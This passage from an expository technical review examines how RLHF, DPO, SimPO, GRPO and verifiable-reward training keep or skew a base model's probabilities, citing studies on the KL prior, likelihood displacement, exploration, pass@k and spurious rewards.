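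A better reward model wouldn't help, because the reward in this example is already perfect. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same broad family doesn't remove the problem either. Stopping training early reduces the skew, but training still pushes the model toward a skewed target.

Changing β doesn't solve the problem in general either. With β at 0.1, the model suggests tea 87% of the time, and as β approaches zero it stops suggesting coffee. A β of about 0.16 happens to give the right 60%, but it would be wrong for another question where the reference model had different starting probabilities.

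The team sampled two responses to each prompt from each of two reference models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The team suspects that differences in response length partly explain the skew.

This measurement probably exaggerates the danger to minority opinions. It compares individual responses, and there are many ways to recommend tea. One tea response can be thousands of times less probable than one coffee response even if the model recommends the two drinks equally often. If every tea response earns the same reward, only their combined probability matters. To show that an opinion is close to disappearing, researchers would have to group the responses by what they recommend.

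### Is the prior a mistake?

The usual reply to Xiao and colleagues is that developers want a prior that favors fluent text. Almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model that has seen only readable text might score some of them highly. Multiplying by π_ref makes these strings extremely rare. Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with preserving the variety in the original model's writing. Even the alternative Xiao and colleagues propose uses the reference model's probabilities to exclude meaningless responses.

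Readers of the blog version disagreed about how far this justifies the penalty. One commenter called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and argued that developers who want ten varied responses should reward variety directly. The commenter still found the penalty useful because it slows the model's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. Another doubted that people will ever give reliable feedback on some complex tasks, in which case staying close to existing text limits the damage from bad feedback.

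The argument from fluency is convincing for gibberish but much less so for A and B, which could be equally fluent. The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it favors a common phrase over a rare one in the same way that it favors English over nonsense. That is useful only if the reference model's probabilities contain information about quality that the reward model lacks. Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that they often don't, since likelihood mostly failed to predict which of several answers to the same question was correct. But those answers were all fairly likely, so the prior could still be useful for excluding much worse text.

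### How DPO removes the prior and puts it back

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the rearranged formula above, in which the reward equals β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) plus β × log Z. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the difference between two rewards. The remaining term is DPO's implicit reward.

Dividing by π_ref keeps a response's initial probability from raising its implicit reward. In the three-response example with fair labels, the ideal DPO model gives C an implicit reward exactly 1 higher than A's, which is the true difference. But users see text sampled from the tuned model, whose probabilities are π_ref × exp(implicit reward/β). With β = 1, that model writes A, a bad response, 51% of the time and C, the good one, 23% of the time, even though its implicit rewards exactly reflect the true differences among all three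 responses.

Dividing by the reference model's probability doesn't correct biased labels. If labellers choose text because it is likely, DPO fits those choices, and the bias becomes part of the implicit reward.

DPO can also count the same preferences twice. Suppose the reference model already gives tea a 60% probability, matching the share of people who prefer it. DPO's prediction of the labellers' choice still starts at 50%, and the labels favour tea 60:40, so training raises tea's probability further. The optimum is 69% with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.1. Bayes' rule works properly only if the prior doesn't already reflect the evidence, and here it does.

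Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a broader result for DPO and a large family of similar losses. They consider a reference model that matches people's preferences on some prompts and is poor on others. Under fairly mild assumptions, any of these losses that improves the model on the poor prompts must make it worse on the good ones, because the loss pulls the model towards the reference model in the same way on every prompt. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse the model gets. "Worse" here means that the model reproduces the spread of people's preferences less accurately, which might not matter to a developer who wants the single most popular answer.

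### Rankings that DPO rarely reverses

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether DPO corrects a reference model that gives the worse response a higher probability. They measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. A range of open preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets, where guessing would usually give 50%.

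They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share s of labellers prefers the chosen response, the ideal model's odds are

π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β).

Here are their results for four models on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β values.

| Model | Per-token average | Ideal | Whole response | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
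| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The whole-response figures are below 50% partly because labellers often choose the longer response, which tends to have a lower total probability. The ideal figures may be somewhat too high because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near certainty, but the gap is still large.

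Chen and colleagues tuned three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because the models became more confident about pairs they already ranked correctly. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on new data was lowest.

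The more strongly the reference model favours the rejected response, the further the loss has to fall before DPO corrects the ranking. Let c be the log of the ratio between the rejected response's probability and the preferred response's probability under the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO has corrected the ranking only once the loss for that pair is no higher than −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β at 0.1 and c at 10, the loss has to fall to 0.31, where the model predicts the labeller's choice with 73% confidence. With c at 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007, where the confidence is 99.3%. For two 200-token responses, a c of 50 is an average difference of only 0.25 in log-probability per token.

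Sometimes the objective doesn't call for the ranking to change. If labellers split 60:40, a well-fitted model should predict 60%, so neither of these pairs would ever flip. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, though. The high ideal accuracies suggest that for most pairs the labels were strong enough to outweigh the prior, but practical training stopped long before that happened.

This is good evidence that DPO leaves many of the reference model's rankings in place, but weaker evidence that the tuned models write bad responses. The tested models hadn't necessarily written either response in a pair, so they might rank the two wrongly without ever producing anything like them. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, it rose with the model's win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses to a baseline's. Once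 the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The researchers suspect that pushing the pairs further apart had begun to damage the writing ability learned in pretraining. If so, some of what the model retains from the reference model may both keep rankings wrong and keep its writing good.

### Training without a reference model

SimPO removes the reference model from the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had noticed the same problem as Chen and colleagues. After DPO training, only about half of the chosen responses in the training data had a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected ones. They made that average the reward:

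r(y) = (β / number of tokens) × log π_θ(y).

The loss also asks for the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin, m:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

SimPO's loss adjusts the likelihoods that the model in training assigns to responses so that they fit the preference labels. The objective therefore has no built-in preference for likely text, even though likelihood appears in the formula. At the start of training, SimPO gives the most weight to pairs where the labels contradict the starting model.

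For example, suppose a chosen response has an average log-likelihood of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −0.5. With β at 2 and a margin of 1, SimPO's loss starts at 2.13. If the averages were swapped, it would start at 0.69. DPO's loss would start at 0.69 in both cases because it measures only changes from the reference model's likelihoods.

SimPO did better than DPO in most of the comparisons that Meng and colleagues report. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. A GPT-4 model judged those responses, so any bias it has toward predictable text might have affected the result. In Chatbot Arena, where human users vote, SimPO moved a Gemma model from 36th to 25th place, although that compares it with the original model and not with a DPO version.

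Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, connect SimPO to an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or variety. Its ideal solution is

π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β),

with no π_ref in it. In the three-response example with β at 0.5, C would get 79% with fair labels. With α at 0.5, it would get 45%, the same as under the KL penalty with fair labels. The prior has gone, but the label bias remains. The match with SimPO isn't exact, because dividing by length and adding a margin don't follow from this derivation. Meng and colleagues added them because they work better.

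An ideal model of this kind gives every possible string the same starting weight, including gibberish. Çağatan and Akgün tested this way of training on new responses from the model itself instead of a fixed set of pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the summaries. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training worked well, all three models over-optimised: they raised the reward model's score at the expense of real quality. At lower learning rates, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was still no better than before tuning.

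The smallest model did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus does not explain why the stable runs were stable. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle-sized model may be partly chance. They suggest that SimPO avoids these failures because its fixed dataset and margin limit how much the model can change.

SimPO also has a prior that doesn't appear in its formula, because training starts from the fine-tuned model's weights. Meng and colleagues found that the model stayed close to this starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate. Taking π_ref out of the loss removes one way the base model influences the result, but the base model's tendencies can still survive because training doesn't change them much.

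### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In the cases so far, the tuned model kept too much of what was already probable. But DPO can make a response less probable even though labellers chose it and the model already favoured it.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose DPO trains on comparisons of C with A and never sees B. With β at 0.5, the ideal solution gives C 45%, A 37% and B 18%. But a model that gives C 5%, A 4% and B 91% has almost exactly the same loss, because the ratio of C to A is nearly the same. Compared with the base model, C has halved and A has fallen by a factor of 15. The loss doesn't penalize the shift to B because B appears in none of the comparisons.

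Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses. To see where it goes, they trained small models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answer, so that answer was already likely when DPO began.

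Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes", so the model reversed its answer even though it had learned the preference.

Razin and colleagues trace this to how the model represents the two responses. If the representations are similar, an update that makes the rejected "Never" less likely also tends to make the preferred "No" less likely. The update also raises the probability of tokens that lie in the direction of the difference between the two representations, which may have little to do with what the preferred answer means. Displacement is therefore most likely when the chosen and rejected responses have similar representations.

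The effect also occurs with answers longer than one word. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop, and worked better than the common fix of adding ordinary next-token training on the chosen responses.

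Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain why that fix is hard to get right. DPO's loss for a pair can approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen response. Extra training on the chosen response counteracts this. But with common settings, it contributes at least ten times as much as DPO does to the update that raises the chosen response's probability, so the model can move a long way from the reference model. If the extra training is weighted too lightly, the original problem returns.

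Their alternative replaces the tuned model's probability for the rejected response in the loss with a weighted mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities for it. The mixture can't fall to zero, so the loss can't keep improving just by suppressing the rejected response. For a single pair, they prove that with an equal mixture the chosen response never falls below half its starting probability, as long as every training step lowers the loss. In the three-response example, that would keep C at 5% or more during training. The method's ideal endpoint for that pair is a probability of one for the chosen response, so the tuned model would eventually lose the reference model's preference for A, along with any chance of producing B.

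## Responses that are never sampled are never rewarded

Exposure can affect a tuned model through the pairs that developers have labelled and through the responses that the model samples during training. The labelled pairs cause less trouble than experience with recommenders would suggest, and the sampled responses cause more.

### How often a pair is compared

A labeller sees both responses in a pair, so showing the pair twice as often roughly doubles each response's wins, and the win rate stays the same.

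Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one true reward for each response, and every pair has some chance of being compared. With unlimited data, the reward model's loss is, apart from a constant, the sum over all pairs of

q(A, B) × KL(true choice probabilities ‖ predicted choice probabilities),

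where q(A, B) is the share of comparisons that involve that pair. Each KL term is zero only when the prediction is exactly right, and the true rewards make every term zero at once. They therefore minimise the loss whatever the values of q, as long as none of them is zero. Inverse propensity weighting would change q and leave the fitted rewards as they were.

*The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning*, a blog post, raises a common worry about data from compar:IA, a French government project that has collected 250,000 votes on chatbot responses. The post argues that voters mostly see the models' common responses, so the data over-represent them. That may well be true, but under the theorem's conditions this over-representation doesn't raise the reward of common responses.

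The conditions don't hold exactly in practice, partly because data are finite. If the true rewards of two responses differ by 1, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons and about 0.7 after 10. The error can go in either direction, so the estimated rewards of rarely compared responses are unreliable but not too low on average.

If a response never appears in any pair, its reward depends entirely on how the reward model generalises from other text, however much data there is.

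The reward model may also be unable to represent the true rewards. For example, one that could use only length and politeness would have to get some pairs wrong. Training would then favor accuracy on common pairs over rare ones, so q would matter after all.

### When labellers disagree

Even a very flexible reward model has this problem if labellers don't share one true reward. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two people judging coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. A model tuned on their pooled choices produced lukewarm coffee, which neither of them wanted. In a similar experiment with text, one simulated labeller preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, and the tuned model wrote many of medium length. The model learned to write both short and long sentences when a single labeller liked both.

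Disagreement also makes the fitted rewards depend on which pairs are common. Take a hypothetical prompt with three possible responses and 100 users. For 95 of the users, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth nothing. The other five value B at 1 and the rest at nothing. On average, then, A is worth 0.19 and B only 0.05. If each user prefers one response to another with probability σ(5 × the difference in value), the win rates are:

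| Comparison | First response wins |
|---|---|
| A against B | 69% |
| A against C | 4.2% |
| B against C | 5.6% |

B does slightly better than A against C because its five fans choose it almost every time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the last two rows alone would predict that B beats A 57% of the time, but B usually loses to A. No set of three rewards fits all three rows. A gets a higher reward than B if the pairs are equally common, but B gets the higher reward if A and B are each compared with C more than about 28 times as often as with each other.

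The example is a small version of a construction in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), which adds a reference model that almost never writes C. With a limit on KL divergence, tuning can then only move the model toward A or B. It moves the model toward B, though A is worth nearly four times as much to the average user. The paper defines distortion as the best average value achievable within the KL limit divided by the tuned model's average value, so distortion here is about 3.8.

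Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with how decisively users choose (the factor of 5 in the example). It can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently of each other. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one relies on labellers often seeing responses that the reference model rarely writes. That could happen when a preference dataset comes from other models, as many do. It is an open question how large the distortion can get if the pairs come from the reference model itself.

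Nash learning from human feedback avoids most of the problem by using the win rates directly instead of fitting a reward. It searches for a model that would win at least half its comparisons against any other model within the same KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion stays below a fixed bound however the pairs are sampled. The bound is about 2.3 if users pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time. The method still needs data on rare responses. If the least-shown response appears half as often, it takes roughly four times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee.

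### What a small sample misses

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own training examples by sampling them. A response with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability of the response | Appears in 16 samples | Appears in 512 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly always |
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 40% |
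| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 5% |

Any particular long text has a far smaller probability than these. The relevant figure is usually the combined probability of all responses that share a good idea, such as every wording of the same proof.

Likely successes have an advantage even when rare ones do turn up. In basic policy-gradient training, the average change to the model's weights is proportional to the sum, over all responses, of

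π(y) × (r(y) − average reward) × ∇ log π(y),

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change that makes response y more likely. The factor π(y) is there because the model writes y that often. A correct response with probability 0.1 therefore counts 100 times as much as an equally correct one with probability 0.001.

Rewarding only sampled responses widens the gap between common and rare correct ones. Suppose that A and C are both correct, with probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, and everything else is wrong. In the simplest model, which has one adjustable score each for A, C and the wrong responses as a group, C's probability falls to about 0.03% by the time 99% of responses are correct. A is then about 2,900 times as common as C, up from 100 times.

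The optimum of the KL-penalised objective would have kept the ratio at 100, since the two rewards are equal. So the extra skew comes from the path that training takes, and a better reward wouldn't remove it. Without a KL penalty, nothing corrects the skew later, because any mixture of A and C earns full reward.

In the same simple model, by contrast, lowering the probability of wrong responses raises the probabilities of A and C by the same proportion, even when C is never sampled. This may help explain a finding cited in *CoRPO* (2025) that training only on penalties for wrong answers worked well, while training only on rewards for right ones reduced variety.

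### Rank bias in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training reasoning models. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability.

If one response in 16 is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9. If nine are correct, eight with the same common solution and one with a rare solution, each gets 0.9. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to a success on a hard prompt, but not to an unusual solution on an easier one. If all 16 responses fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, apart from any effect of the KL penalty.

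In the theorem-proving experiment described earlier, GRPO failed to reinforce the least likely correct proofs. He and colleagues call this rank bias. The model had written these proofs, so a lack of sampling can't explain the bias. GRPO's loss doesn't favour likely proofs either, and the researchers suspect the optimiser, which turns the loss into changes in the weights. The bias isn't limited to proofs, since they also found it in a toy problem where a small network chose among 128 actions.

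They tried two remedies. The first, the unlikeliness reward, ranks the 32 attempts at a theorem by probability and reduces the reward for correct proofs by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable. Wrong proofs still get no reward. The second is to update the model more than once on each batch. GRPO stops raising a response's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, so when the likely proofs reach that limit, later updates act on the others.

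| Method | Theorems solved during training, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Both remedies | 8,065 |

The model was given each theorem only once, so it hadn't already trained on these. All the runs with a remedy also used a KL penalty five times as strong, but a run with only the stronger penalty did little better than the untrained model. With both remedies, training became more likely to raise the probability of rare correct proofs than of common ones. But the success rate was slightly lower when the model had only one or two attempts, and the second update added about 70 seconds per batch.

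I expect the unlikeliness reward to be riskier outside mathematics. Lean guarantees that every rare proof earning the larger reward is correct, but a reward model might overrate some strange responses, and training would then reinforce those most. Neither remedy can reinforce a proof that isn't among the 32 attempts.

### Why fresh samples help

DPO normally trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, while online methods keep sampling from the model as it changes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the two in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the distribution that produced the training responses assigns to good responses.

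DPO can provably fail badly unless the reference model gives a reasonable probability to every response that any tuned model might produce. Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this only for responses from tuned models within a certain KL distance of the reference model, as long as the reward model's scores have an upper limit.

The proof uses three responses, and the reference model generates only two of them. DPO can learn the difference in reward between those two almost perfectly and still move probability to the third, much as the model in the earlier example moved 91% of its probability to B. An online method would sample the third response and receive a very large KL penalty for it.

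Song and colleagues proposed a fix called HyPO, which keeps DPO's labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on the model's own new responses. The penalty needs no extra labels. For summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, but it still did worse than full reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%.

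Fresh samples of this kind stop a model from drifting towards bad responses. Finding good ones is a separate problem, which generalisation sometimes solves. In another example from Song and colleagues, three responses lie along a single scale, and the reference model gives each a third of the probability. If the labels show only that the middle response beats the worst one, training favours whatever feature distinguishes the two. The best response has the most of that feature, so it gains probability even though no labeller has seen it. A moderate update could move the probabilities to 9% for the worst response, 24% for the middle one and 67% for the best. The response the labellers chose becomes less likely, as a developer would want in this case.

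### Exploring on purpose

When generalisation doesn't lead to the good response, ordinary online training may take a very long time to find it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this for online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, has them labelled and retrains. Even with only two possible responses, some reference models produce the better one so rarely that training can easily miss it for ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 when β is 0.01.

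Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, makes two changes. It compares each new response with one from the reference model, and it adds a term to the loss that lowers the probability of the reference model's responses. This term moves probability towards text that the model has tried less, and the next labels show whether that text is good. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs doesn't depend on how well the reference model covers the good responses.

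XPO's gains in tests were small. After three rounds of XPO training, a version of Llama 3 8B scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. The same procedure without the exploration term gave 27.3% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by three or four points, so the differences could be chance. A simpler approach by another team, which sampled eight responses per prompt and compared the best with the worst, scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1%).

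Other methods reward novelty directly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) measures novelty from the model's hidden states, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the same bonus on tasks graded with rubrics. If 15 of 16 responses have similar hidden states, the one that differs gets the largest bonus. Unlike a bonus based on probability, this one could avoid rewarding an odd rewording of a common idea. But garbled text can also be novel, so the bonus must still be combined with a reliable reward.

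Even deliberate exploration may need many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, distinguish the number of rewards a method must collect from the number of responses it must generate. Clever exploration can keep the number of rewards low even when coverage is poor. But the number of responses can't be much lower than the largest ratio between a response's probability under the ideal tuned model and its probability under the reference model, up to a ceiling that depends on β. If the ideal model would nearly always give an answer that the reference model gives once in 1,000 attempts, training may need about 1,000 samples to find it.

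Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, still generates many responses from the reference model, but it collects rewards only when a pair differs in some new way from those already scored. They also prove that methods that only change the training objective, as XPO does, can't in general keep both the number of rewards and the computing time low. Their proofs apply to a simplified model, equivalent to one in which only the last layer is trained, so the results may not hold for full-scale tuning.

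Exploring one step at a time could take far fewer attempts. Suppose a solution needs ten unusual steps, and the model takes each of them one time in ten. It would write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If each step could be judged before the model moved to the next, it would need only about ten tries per step. Foster and colleagues prove that a reduction of this kind is possible, on the further assumption that a model of the type being trained can reproduce the ideal model token by token.

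## What tuned models produce that their base models do not

If tuning only moves probability between responses that the base model could already write, a good prompt or enough samples should get similar responses from the base model. Tuned responses that can't be obtained this way would suggest that tuning added something new. Comparisons of tuned models' outputs with their base models' outputs mostly support the first view, with some exceptions.

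### Tuned responses are usually better

In the best-known early result, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred responses from a tuned model, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, an untuned model with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. Adding a few examples of good answers to GPT-3's prompt cut this to 71%, so prompting closed only part of the gap.

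Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. A GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred stories from the fully tuned versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge might favour predictable text, but the gap was also large on grade-school maths problems, whose answers a program can check. The base model solved 56% of them per attempt, and the version trained to reason before answering solved 93%.

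Preferences don't fully explain this, because the reasoning version had first learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone solved only 50% to 61% of the same problems, about as many as the base model.

### What a prompt can recover

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues took responses from a tuned Llama 2 model and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the text before it. The tuned model's choice was the base model's first choice about 78% of the time and among its top three about 92% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and disclaimers. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a fixed prompt with three example answers. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the stronger base models did about as well with this prompt as tuned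 models.

The token figures make the two models look more alike than they are, because a base model can rank nearly every token of a response highly and still have almost no chance of generating it. If 8% of the tokens in a 200-token response (16 tokens) fall outside the base model's top three, and the base model gives each of them a probability of 1%, those 16 tokens alone make the response 10³² times less likely.

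*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared whole responses and found that one response from a tuned model often contains information spread across several responses from its base model. Given examples and hints about what to include, base models wrote responses about as similar to the tuned ones as the tuned ones were to each other. The hints matter, though, because deciding what to include is part of writing a good response.

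These experiments show what a base model can write, but not why tuning favors some of those outputs over others. Training that rewards accuracy and training that rewards familiarity would both favor outputs the base model can already write. To tell the two apart, researchers need a reward they know is correct.

### Counting attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no labeller or reward model that could favour familiar text. If training still concentrates on outputs that were already likely, the cause must be the sampling, the algorithm or any KL penalty.

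The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
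| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The tuned model is much better for someone who asks once, while the base model solves more problems if it gets many tries.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this crossover in maths, programming and visual reasoning. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems on one maths benchmark than its tuned version did. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the tuned models could.

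A base model might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 hard grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For the tuned model, the count was 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass a set of tests.

They also measured how predictable the tuned model's solutions were to the base model. These solutions were about as predictable as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions, as we would expect if training had moved probability towards what was already likely. This is the study's most direct evidence about frequency, but it comes from only two problems.

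Yue and colleagues found that adding a small KL penalty did not help preserve the base model's range. The model did about as well with the penalty as without it when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128.

Smaller tests gave similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a tuned model solved 29 problems that its base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. *What Broke & Why* reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its tuned version solved 19, which led the team to cancel a longer training run. With only 30 problems, a difference of one is very weak evidence, but a large gain would probably have shown up.

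The improvement is still real. A person with a hard problem and no way to check the answer gets little from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. Raising that success rate to nine in ten is a large gain in quality, even if the base model could already write every correct solution.

### Can longer training go further?

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, replied that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped too soon. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argue that models can discover new solutions if they train for long enough on unfamiliar kinds of problem. They trained for more steps on more varied tasks, and periodically reset the reference model.

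Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to the measure. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives and so lower pass@256 on other problems. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

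A fall in the total can therefore hide some gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more went from solved to unsolved. Some of this turnover must be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 new attempts without any training. Their second experiment, which trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, is more convincing. It raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, this training could work only by making wrong answers less likely.

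Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, including a later ProRL model, with the models they started from. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is giving an answer before the token limit.
- Reliability is being right more often once finished.
- Reach is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus any losses of the same kind.

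With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers accounted for 82% of the change in models with up to 7 billion parameters. When the starting models had room to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and maths test sets, even though a problem counted as out of reach after only eight failed attempts. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the tuned model solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up after resampling or a close reading.

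At the ProRL model's own training limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more often. That counts against the strongest reading of ProRL's claim, but Yang didn't test the unfamiliar kinds of task on which the claim depends. All 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, most of them from a stronger model's solutions, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

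The clearest case of something new comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, using data that showed only one rule applied at a time. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" straight into "a".

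The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 held-out problems, and none at the two hardest levels, when given 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It learned in stages what would almost never appear in one attempt. It first got better at single steps, then began combining them, and later reused the combinations.

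Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. It learned compressed solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training, and applied them to a pattern that training had never required. In Yang's terms, much of the gain on the symbol task would count as finishing, because the pretrained model might have solved more of the problems if it had had room for every step. But the shortcuts were new, and training rewarded them for getting the right result, regardless of how rare they had been.

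### Gains from random rewards

The experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues showed that rewarding a model's own majority answers can raise its accuracy for a while. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that even random rewards can do so. They used several different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that initially scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
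|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. On a competition written after the Qwen model's training data ended, correct rewards clearly worked better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

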